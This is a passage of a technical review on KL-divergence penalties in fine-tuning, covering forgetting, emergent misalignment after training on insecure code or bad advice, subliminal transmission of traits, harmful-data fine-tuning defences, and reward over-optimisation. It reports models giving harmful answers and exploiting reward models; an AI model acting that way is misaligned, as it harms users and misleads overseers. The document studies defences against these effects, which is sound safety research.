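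This supports the choice of data more than the direction of the divergence, because the target in the reverse case already contains the old behaviour and the supervised data does not. The paper also proves that if a fraction of the supervised examples comes from the old behaviour, the best model gives the old behaviour exactly that fraction of its probability. The paper's theoretical model has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. In a real model, supervised training on chemistry questions doesn't directly lower the probability of a poem when a user asks for one, so the theorem can't explain that kind of forgetting.

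### Learning from documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the link between KL and forgetting in a setting without rewards. They trained models on documents, either 5,000 invented news stories or 3,226 biomedical texts, and measured forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. For each model and dataset, they correlated forgetting with the average KL per token on the training documents.

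| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A positive correlation means that models further from the reference model forgot more. On the news stories the correlations are mostly moderate, and on the biomedical texts three of the four are negative. Each is calculated from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting in general, which leaves less variation to explain. None of the methods was reinforcement learning. The results show that the R² of 0.96 can't be assumed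 to hold in other settings, but they are too few to refute the general link between divergence and forgetting.

The inputs may matter more here than the sample size, because predicting the next word of a news story is a different task from answering a user. A penalty measured on the news stories, with a coefficient of 0.1, protected the models' existing abilities unevenly. Training on the stories lowered the mathematics score of the Qwen model with seven billion weights from 49.9% to 24.5%, and the penalty raised it only to 27.6%. For the version with three billion weights, the penalty raised the mathematics score from 23.9% to 36.2%, close to the original 37.2%, but lowered accuracy on questions about the news from 44.6% to 37.4%. For Llama, instruction following was slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

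Their own method does better by training the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. The copy is given the start of a document and predicts the next sentence, and the tuned model learns to match those predictions without the start. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is the whole training loss. With settings chosen to limit forgetting, the larger Qwen model answered 44.2% of the news questions correctly and still scored 44.3% in mathematics. The targets come from the model itself, so this result fits the view that targets close to a model's own outputs cause less forgetting.

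### *RL Forgets!*

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting by using narrow tasks, or old datasets that might have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text as input, on five recent tasks, one after another, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks, measured straight after training on each task and again at the end.

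| Method | 2B: when learned | 2B: at the end | 4B: when learned | 4B: at the end | 8B: when learned | 8B: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.5% | 35.3% | 62.8% | 40.3% | 62.6% | 42.6% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 66.1% | 56.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 58.7% | 52.2% | – | – |
| GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 70.1% | 55.9% | 69.4% | 55.6% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 53.8% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 67.5% |

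GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting in this test. GRPO without a penalty lost about ten points at every size, although supervised training lost at least twenty.

In Luo and colleagues' results, the usual KL penalty, computed on the current task's prompts with a coefficient of 0.04, reduced forgetting in both the 4B and 2B models, although they write that it fails to do so. Forgetting fell from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4B model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the 2B model. In the 4B model, the penalty reduced new learning by less than a point, and final accuracy rose by 3.7 points. In the 2B model, it reduced new learning by 7.1 points, which outweighed the benefit. These results suggest that the penalty reduced forgetting partly by limiting what the models learned, and more than half of the forgetting remained in both.

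#### A weight penalty derived from outputs

Luo and colleagues' bound requires old-task prompts, which a developer may no longer have. They therefore replace the old-task divergence with its Fisher approximation, the same step that leads to elastic weight consolidation. To avoid computing the Fisher matrix, they assume that the model's answers depend most on the weights that moved furthest while it learned a task. After each task, CPO adds the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved furthest (10% in the smallest model) to a protected set, and it penalises moving protected weights in later training.

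The 4B model lost 2.4 points with CPO, compared with 14.1 with GSPO, the method CPO builds on. Before any training, the same model averaged 59.5% on eleven outside benchmarks. After all five tasks, it averaged 64.3% with CPO and 50.9% with GSPO. CPO helped less in the smallest model, which still lost 11.5 points.

The derivation explains only part of this success. It assumes plain gradient descent, in which weights with larger gradients move further, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. The Fisher formula also requires a squared penalty, but with a squared penalty on the protected weights, the 4B model finished at 57.4%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.9%. It reached 67.3% only with a penalty on absolute changes. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters.

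Luo and colleagues also measured the old-task divergence directly, on answers written by earlier versions of the model. It was much lower with CPO than with GSPO, especially after the later tasks. So a weight penalty can keep outputs close on prompts that training never revisits, if it protects the right weights. But the comparison doesn't test whether old-task divergence predicts forgetting better than new-task divergence does.

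One small study suggests that divergence on old tasks can also be a misleading measure of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured the KL on the tasks they wanted it to retain. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the supervised model, even though its divergence was larger. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that had mattered for the original model's answers to the science questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. This doesn't contradict the bound, which allows a large divergence without any loss. The comparison is odd, though, because the reinforcement learning run started from the supervised model, not the original.

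### When new-task divergence can stand in for old-task divergence

The two-weight model suggests why the evidence looks mixed. Under gradient descent on (1, 0), the change on (0.6, 0.8) is always 0.6 times the change on (1, 0), however long training lasts, so one change is enough to predict the other exactly. For the input (0, 1) the factor is zero, so the output there stays the same however much the output on (1, 0) changes. The factor depends on how much the two inputs share. ParityMNIST had one old task and one new task, so hundreds of runs could fall on one curve, while Chen and colleagues' comparison mixed tasks that probably had very different factors.

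Divergence measured on the new task's inputs is a reasonable way to rank training runs by how much the model forgets, provided the runs start from the same reference model and learn the same task. It is particularly useful when the methods differ as much as supervised training and reinforcement learning do. Measuring it takes little compute, and a developer can track it during training. A threshold found on one task should not be applied to another, and the evidence that divergence can rank similar supervised methods is poor.

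When a particular ability has to survive fine-tuning, such as refusing dangerous requests, divergence measured on the new task can substitute for a separate test only if the training prompts include enough requests of that kind. Otherwise the developer needs to collect some and run both the original and fine-tuned models on them. A few hundred inputs were enough for Benjamin and colleagues' image classifier, though rare behaviours would need more. The same prompts can be used in the penalty, with a separate set held back for testing. These tests can still miss side effects that nobody thought to look for, such as the nineteenth-century persona that followed training on archaic bird names. Measuring divergence on questions about birds would not have revealed that persona, but a broad sample of ordinary user prompts would have been more likely to.

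## What the penalty prevents and what it stops a model from learning

A KL penalty applies to every change in a model's outputs, whether or not the developer wants it. At some strength, it might block the side effects of fine-tuning and still allow the intended learning, but the formula does not guarantee that such a strength exists. Experiments on emergent misalignment can test this because they measure an intended change and an unwanted one in the same model.

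### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including racist and sexist remarks and suggestions of self-harm. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical and legal advice, and in models with only half a billion weights. Some think the model forgets its safety training, while others think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model could already imitate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

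The measurements are also fragile. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the misalignment rate for the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor properties of the training data, such as response length, can strongly affect the result. Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

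### A penalty measured on the harmful examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for safeguards that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets, one of code with hidden vulnerabilities and three of subtly dangerous legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples. For the KL penalty, they used a coefficient of 0.1 and compared the tuned and reference models on the harmful examples, not on general questions.

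Each tuned model then answered 24 open-ended general questions. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The same test on 30 held-out questions from each dataset measured how well the model had learned the narrow behaviour. A good safeguard should reduce the first figure and leave the second alone, since the narrow behaviour stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach. These are the results for the smaller model:

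| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | With KL penalty | Narrow misalignment, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset, along with 31% to 62% of the narrow behaviour. The larger model showed the same pattern. When it was trained on medical data, the penalty reduced its general misalignment from 35.42% to 2.50% and its narrow misalignment from 64.33% to 37.67%.

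Each figure comes from a single run. For the smaller model on legal data, Kaczér and colleagues report general misalignment with the penalty as 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, with the same settings. Differences of about one percentage point therefore mean little, but a fall from 25% to 2% is too large to be this kind of noise. When they had GPT-4o grade a subset of the answers instead, the scores changed but the methods ranked in the same order.

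Varying the coefficient shows how the two effects separate:

| Coefficient | Code, general | Code, narrow | Medical, general | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.01% | 51.60% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 5.68% | 0.00% | 0.79% |

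As the KL penalty increases, general misalignment falls before the narrow behaviour does. On code, a coefficient of 0.03 removes 87% of the general misalignment and barely reduces the narrow behaviour. On medical data, the same coefficient only halves the general misalignment, and a coefficient of 0.1 removes most of it but also removes almost a third of the narrow behaviour.

In the linear model with two weights, a penalty on the training input shrinks the intended change and the side effect in the same proportion, so the linear model doesn't predict this gap. The scoring threshold is one likely reason for it. An answer whose alignment rating rises from 25 to 35 no longer counts as misaligned. If the general answers lie closer to the threshold than the narrow ones, a modest shift is enough that most of the general answers no longer count as misaligned.

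*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found a similar trade-off across a wider set of alignment measures. As the coefficient rose, the measures that fine-tuning had changed generally moved back towards their levels in the original model, though not with every increase.

### Tasks that contradict the original model

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty interferes with harmless tasks. One task was arithmetic with redefined symbols. In the first altered version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Another task was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, by quoting from a passage. The scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers.

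| Task | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, usual symbols | 40.82% | 37.00% | 48.20% |
| Arithmetic, first altered version | 0.00% | 30.00% | 0.00% |
| Arithmetic, second altered version | 1.00% | 34.30% | 1.00% |
| Arithmetic, third altered version | 0.00% | 37.68% | 0.00% |
| Faroese questions | 0.00% | 41.60% | 44.55% |

On the altered arithmetic, the penalised model did no better than the untrained one. The penalty coefficient of 0.1 is too small to explain this by itself. With a forward penalty, even a token that the reference model never produces should reach a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, at the optimum. With a reverse penalty, a token whose probability under the reference model is one in a million should still reach about 0.69.

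Training may have stopped far short of the optimum, or the code may have applied the penalty more strongly than the coefficient suggests, for instance by summing it over tokens while averaging the task loss. The result shows that a KL penalty can completely prevent a model from learning a task, but the model might have learned this one under a weaker penalty.

In Faroese, the penalised model scored three points higher than the plain one. This is probably more than chance, since five repeats of plain fine-tuning averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71. The original model can presumably copy a phrase from a passage in other languages, and it may have had to learn little more than how to do the same in Faroese. Altered arithmetic, by contrast, requires the model to abandon answers that it gives with near certainty. How much the penalty hinders learning seems to depend on how little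 probability the original model gives to the answers it has to learn, not on how unfamiliar the subject is.

The penalty also slowed reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Without it, GRPO raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 87.7% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3. With a coefficient of 1, it was 61.3%, lower than before training.

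### Interleaved data and a penalty on activations

The same study tested an alternative to the KL penalty that penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers. It did not help. On legal data, general misalignment was 26.75% with the activation penalty and 25.29% without. But raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 1 barely changed the narrow behaviour either, so it may have been too weak throughout to restrain anything, which makes the result poor evidence against activation penalties in general.

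The other alternative changes the training data rather than the loss. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in harmless questions and answers equal to 5% of the training set. In the smaller model, this cut general misalignment to 2.33% on legal data and 4.42% on medical data, while preserving almost all of the narrow behaviour. A refined version chose examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, and excluded refusals. It cut general misalignment further, to 0.79% and 1.48%, and did not interfere with the altered arithmetic.

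Interleaving also has drawbacks. With its refined version, 15% of the smaller model's general answers were incoherent after legal training, compared with 2% with the KL penalty. In the larger model, general misalignment after medical training was 7.89% with refined interleaving, three times the figure with the KL penalty. Refined interleaving did better only when the extra data was increased to 20%.

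A third version used harmless prompts but replaced the answers with the original model's own. Because the supervised loss is a forward KL up to a constant, training on these answers amounts to a noisy forward penalty measured on general prompts. For the larger model, the comparison with the penalty on the harmful examples is striking:

| Safeguard | Legal, general | Legal, narrow | Medical, general | Medical, narrow |
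|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.83% | 31.33% | 35.42% | 64.33% |
| KL penalty on the harmful examples | 5.83% | 7.67% | 2.50% | 37.67% |
| Original model's answers, 20% extra data | 0.18% | 25.25% | 2.25% | 61.96% |

Measuring the divergence on general prompts gave equal or better protection and preserved far more of the narrow behaviour. These are again single runs, and in the smaller model the method was weaker than the KL penalty on medical data (4.92% against 1.58%). Still, the result suggests that much of the failure to learn the narrow behaviour in these experiments came from penalising the model on the examples it was supposed to learn, which fits the general argument about the choice of inputs.

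### Why the broad solution is closer in weights

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) also studied which inputs to measure the KL penalty on. They measured it on other domains and obtained a model whose bad behaviour stayed within the domain it was trained on, which shows that the network can represent a narrow solution. Ordinary fine-tuning instead leads to bad behaviour in other domains too. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the finding, this happens because the broad solution needs a smaller change in weights and is more stable.

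This is a real example of what happened in the linear model with two weights, where the change with the side effect was also the shorter one. If the narrow solution lies further from the original weights than the broad one, a limit on weight distance that excludes the broad solution also excludes the narrow one. If the limit is loose enough to allow both, gradient descent tends towards the broad one. An L2 penalty on the weights would also favour the broad solution.

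The protection was also temporary, and misalignment returned after a short period of further training without the penalty. The KL term had penalised the broad solution without making the narrow one any better at reducing the task loss, so training moved back towards the easier, broad solution once the term was removed. A company that releases a model's weights can't rely on a penalty used in its own fine-tuning to protect the model when someone else fine-tunes it.

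Restricting the direction of the weight change doesn't necessarily help either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that carry the broad misalignment. Blocking weight updates along those directions left broad misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the block. Removing the same directions from the activations throughout training eliminated the broad misalignment, but also reduced the model's score on the narrow task from 0.902 to zero. The network could apparently reach the same activations through other weight changes, and the narrow task depended on those activations.

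### Lower learning rates and early stopping

However, some methods that only reduce how far the weights move do work. One is lowering the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. Over the same number of steps, a lower rate generally keeps the weights closer to their starting values. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference in alignment score, on a ten-point scale, between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. The lower rate reduced this gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points (a 76.5% reduction) and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate, and a better one may exist.

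Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open-weight models on the same data and saved them at intervals. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. Including models that became misaligned in only one run, there were seven misaligned runs. In five of these, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 in one run, and its alignment fell sharply only afterwards. These earlier checkpoints may still have been slightly misaligned, because a test of 720 answers can miss a small effect.

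Both methods depend on the model learning the task before the misbehaviour spreads. This did not happen when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the eventual fall in training loss, and early stopping could not preserve 90% of that fall in any of them. The training examples were about harming people, so they overlapped with what the alignment test measured.

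Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found much the same with risky financial advice. In most of their comparisons, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but none made it substantially better aligned at an equal or lower loss. In such cases, a weight-side method reduces misalignment mainly by reducing learning, as a KL penalty on the harmful examples does.

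Early stopping may also leave misbehaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein told the models to be evil or malicious, for example. Under three hostile instructions, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. That was close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of a version trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, early stopping seems to have prevented more of the damage. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version misbehaved 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

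### Penalties that fade during training

A penalty can vary in strength during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested fading penalties against subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. For instance, a teacher told to love owls can pass on the preference through lists of numbers, usually when teacher and student start from the same model. Filtering the data for mentions of the trait doesn't prevent this.

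Their method holds a forward KL penalty at a coefficient of 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. They trained five student models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on worked solutions to mathematics problems, written by teacher models that had a favourite animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability that a student named its teacher's favourite animal by 3.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.85 points with the penalty. Mathematics accuracy rose by an average of 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The gap was much larger for one model, Llama-3-8B, which gained 34.8 points without the penalty and 27.5 with it. Stopping training when the validation loss levelled off did not prevent the students from picking up the preference.

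A second experiment compared schedules more clearly. It tested whether a small Qwen model would learn mathematics from a teacher that solved the problems in French, without starting to answer English questions in French.

| Penalty schedule | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
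| Full strength for one pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first pass prevented almost all the French and kept most of the gain in mathematics. The French figures are averages over the whole of training, which puts the schedule with no penalty in the first two passes at a disadvantage. But that schedule also gave much lower accuracy than the early one, so the case for early penalties doesn't depend on those averages.

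In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiment, answering in French stayed rare during two passes without any penalty, whereas misalignment came back quickly in Soligo and colleagues' experiment. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify why French stayed rare. By the end of the first pass, the student may have learned to use English for English questions and French for the training format, leaving little to gain from spreading French further. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment this way but couldn't do so reliably, so their results don't show that a fading penalty would prevent it.

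*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) transmitted malicious responses to a Qwen model and found that ordinary KL penalties reduced task accuracy along with misalignment. Without a penalty, 29.6% of responses were misaligned and task accuracy was 99.9%. A coefficient of 2 reduced misalignment to 9.9% and accuracy to 91.1%, and a coefficient of 5 reduced them to 3.6% and 87.6%. Penalising movement only along the single activation direction linked to the trait reduced misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. This targeted penalty preserves more accuracy because it leaves all other changes alone, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

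### KL measured on safety data only

The penalty can also be targeted by choosing which inputs it applies to. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers customers who mix harmful examples into ordinary training data. As a defence, the company has a set of 100 harmful requests with safe replies, and the method penalises KL(reference || tuned) only on these, so training can still change the model's answers to the customer's own examples.

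A second component handles conflicts between the two goals. At each step, the program computes one gradient for the customer's task and another for the safety penalty. If they conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that points against the safety gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), it uses (3, 0) for the task.

In the main test, Gemma-3-4B learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 examples, up to a quarter of them harmful. With a quarter harmful, the plainly fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies to 53.8% of harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2%. Accuracy on the reviews with SafeGrad was 93.9%, almost the same as with plain fine-tuning.

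The KL loss was particularly useful when safety examples were scarce. With only ten examples, unsafe replies fell to 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when the model trained on the safe replies with the ordinary supervised loss. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra information in the reference model's full output distribution.

However, the gradient correction probably accounts for much of the benefit. When a fifth of the data was harmful, 32.7% of replies were unsafe with safety examples mixed in, 11.7% with the correction and an ordinary loss, and 4.4% with the correction and KL. KL was not tested without the correction. The KL version also used nearly twice as much memory and time as the ordinary-loss version, partly because it kept a separate reference model. The training used LoRA, so switching the adapter off could have provided the original model's outputs without a second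 copy.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) narrows the penalty further by applying it to safety-related tokens instead of whole answers. Such methods suit a developer who wants to preserve refusals and can supply examples of them. SafeGrad's safety examples and test requests both came from versions of the BeaverTails dataset, so its results show protection on requests much like those used in the penalty. Emergent misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored, and a set of harmful requests contains few questions like that.

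## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

A limit on the KL divergence puts an exact limit on how common any kind of answer can become. Sort all possible answers to a prompt into two groups, "harmful" and "not harmful". Write p for the reference model's probability of giving a harmful answer and q for the tuned model's. Pooling outputs never increases a KL divergence, so

q · ln( q / p ) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q) / (1 − p) ) ≤ KL(tuned || reference)

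Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million times. Raising that rate to one in two requires a reverse KL of at least 6.2 nats. A reverse KL of 0.1 nats allows a rate of at most 1.2%. For rare events like this, that limit is much stricter than the one from Pinsker's inequality, which would allow 22% at 0.1 nats.

Forward KL protects far less against new behaviour. It averages over the reference model's answers, which are almost never harmful, so it increases only because the fine-tuned model gives those answers less often. Making half of the fine-tuned model's answers harmful halves the probability of each of the others, which gives a forward KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

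| Divergence for the whole answer (nats) | Per token, for 500 tokens | Most harmful answers possible, reverse KL | Most harmful answers possible, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 6.2 | 0.012 | 50% | 99.8% |

Per-token figures make these amounts look small. A training log can show 0.012 nats per token for a model that gives harmful answers half the time. Even at the 1.2% in the second row, a service that gives a million answers a day would go from one harmful answer a day to about 12,000.

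The limit applies to each prompt separately, while developers usually measure an average over many prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could consist of 6.2 nats on one prompt in 62 and no change on the others. The model would then give harmful answers to those prompts half the time. The calculation also requires the full divergence, because a sum over only the most probable tokens can miss this kind of change.

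Reverse KL does not absolutely rule out any answer. It would be infinite for an answer that the reference model can never give, but the softmax function never produces a probability of exactly zero, so even a language model's least likely answers remain possible.

### Reward over-optimisation

Undirected drift is unlikely to use all the permitted divergence to make harmful answers more likely. Reward training can do so if the reward model scores those answers highest. If harmful answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the optimum under a reverse KL penalty keeps the relative probabilities of answers within each group unchanged, so the model reaches the limit in the table exactly.

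The best-known measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 models. To avoid the cost of human judges, they replaced them with a "gold" reward model with six billion weights. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

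With d for the square root of the reverse KL, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25. In general, the gain returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

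Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. Best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as probable as before. At n = 1,000, its divergence is 5.9 nats and a one-in-a-million answer stays below 0.1%, whereas another method with the same divergence could raise that answer's probability to nearly 50%.

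"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests whether the KL penalty itself helps. At a given divergence, models trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no better gold scores. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. According to the paper, this result may depend heavily on the training settings. All its other reinforcement learning experiments were run without a penalty.

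*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, so doing without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. When GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

#### How much divergence the data can support

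A reward model trained on more human choices should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement from M comparisons and a reverse KL of at most K nats:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2sM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, which is assumed to be normally distributed, and s is the share of candidate answers relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the limit grows with the square root of the divergence, as the gold score did at first in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the other term is smaller, further divergence cannot raise the limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit can keep rising for only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

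To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight model. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) predicted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. But ln M did almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. The results are strong evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, not reinforcement learning. The limit they tested explains why gains stop, but it doesn't explain why quality falls.

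### Heavy-tailed reward errors

With some reward errors, the reward can rise without the answers improving, even when the divergence is tiny. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. Their result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding a large value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model has both an arbitrarily high average reward and a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

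The proof works by raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, because the affected answers are rare but each earns more than t. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for c = 10 when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| t | New probability of exceeding t | Reverse KL, heavy tail (nats) | Reverse KL, light tail (nats) |
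|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence as t grows, whereas with the light tail the required divergence stays near 10 nats because extreme rewards are so improbable.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence cannot change its average much. That guarantee fails if harm is heavy-tailed, so that a few very rare answers do enormous damage.

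The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty coefficient would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve quality. They worry more about training with a cap on the divergence, because a model near the cap can raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme. In that case, they expect true quality to end up little better than at the start.

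"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports measurements suggesting that real reward models are light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because 16,000 samples give little information about rarer events, the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.026.

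Kwa and colleagues prove that a weaker penalty leads to ever higher quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so the errors in their reward models probably depended on quality. This can happen, as in one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, when the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones, with errors that average zero. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and strong optimisation selects those.

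A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, cannot have a heavy tail. If one in a million of the original model's outputs uses an exploit, raising the average reward by half a point through that exploit requires a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. But bounding the reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would become insensitive to the size of very large gains and losses.

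### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

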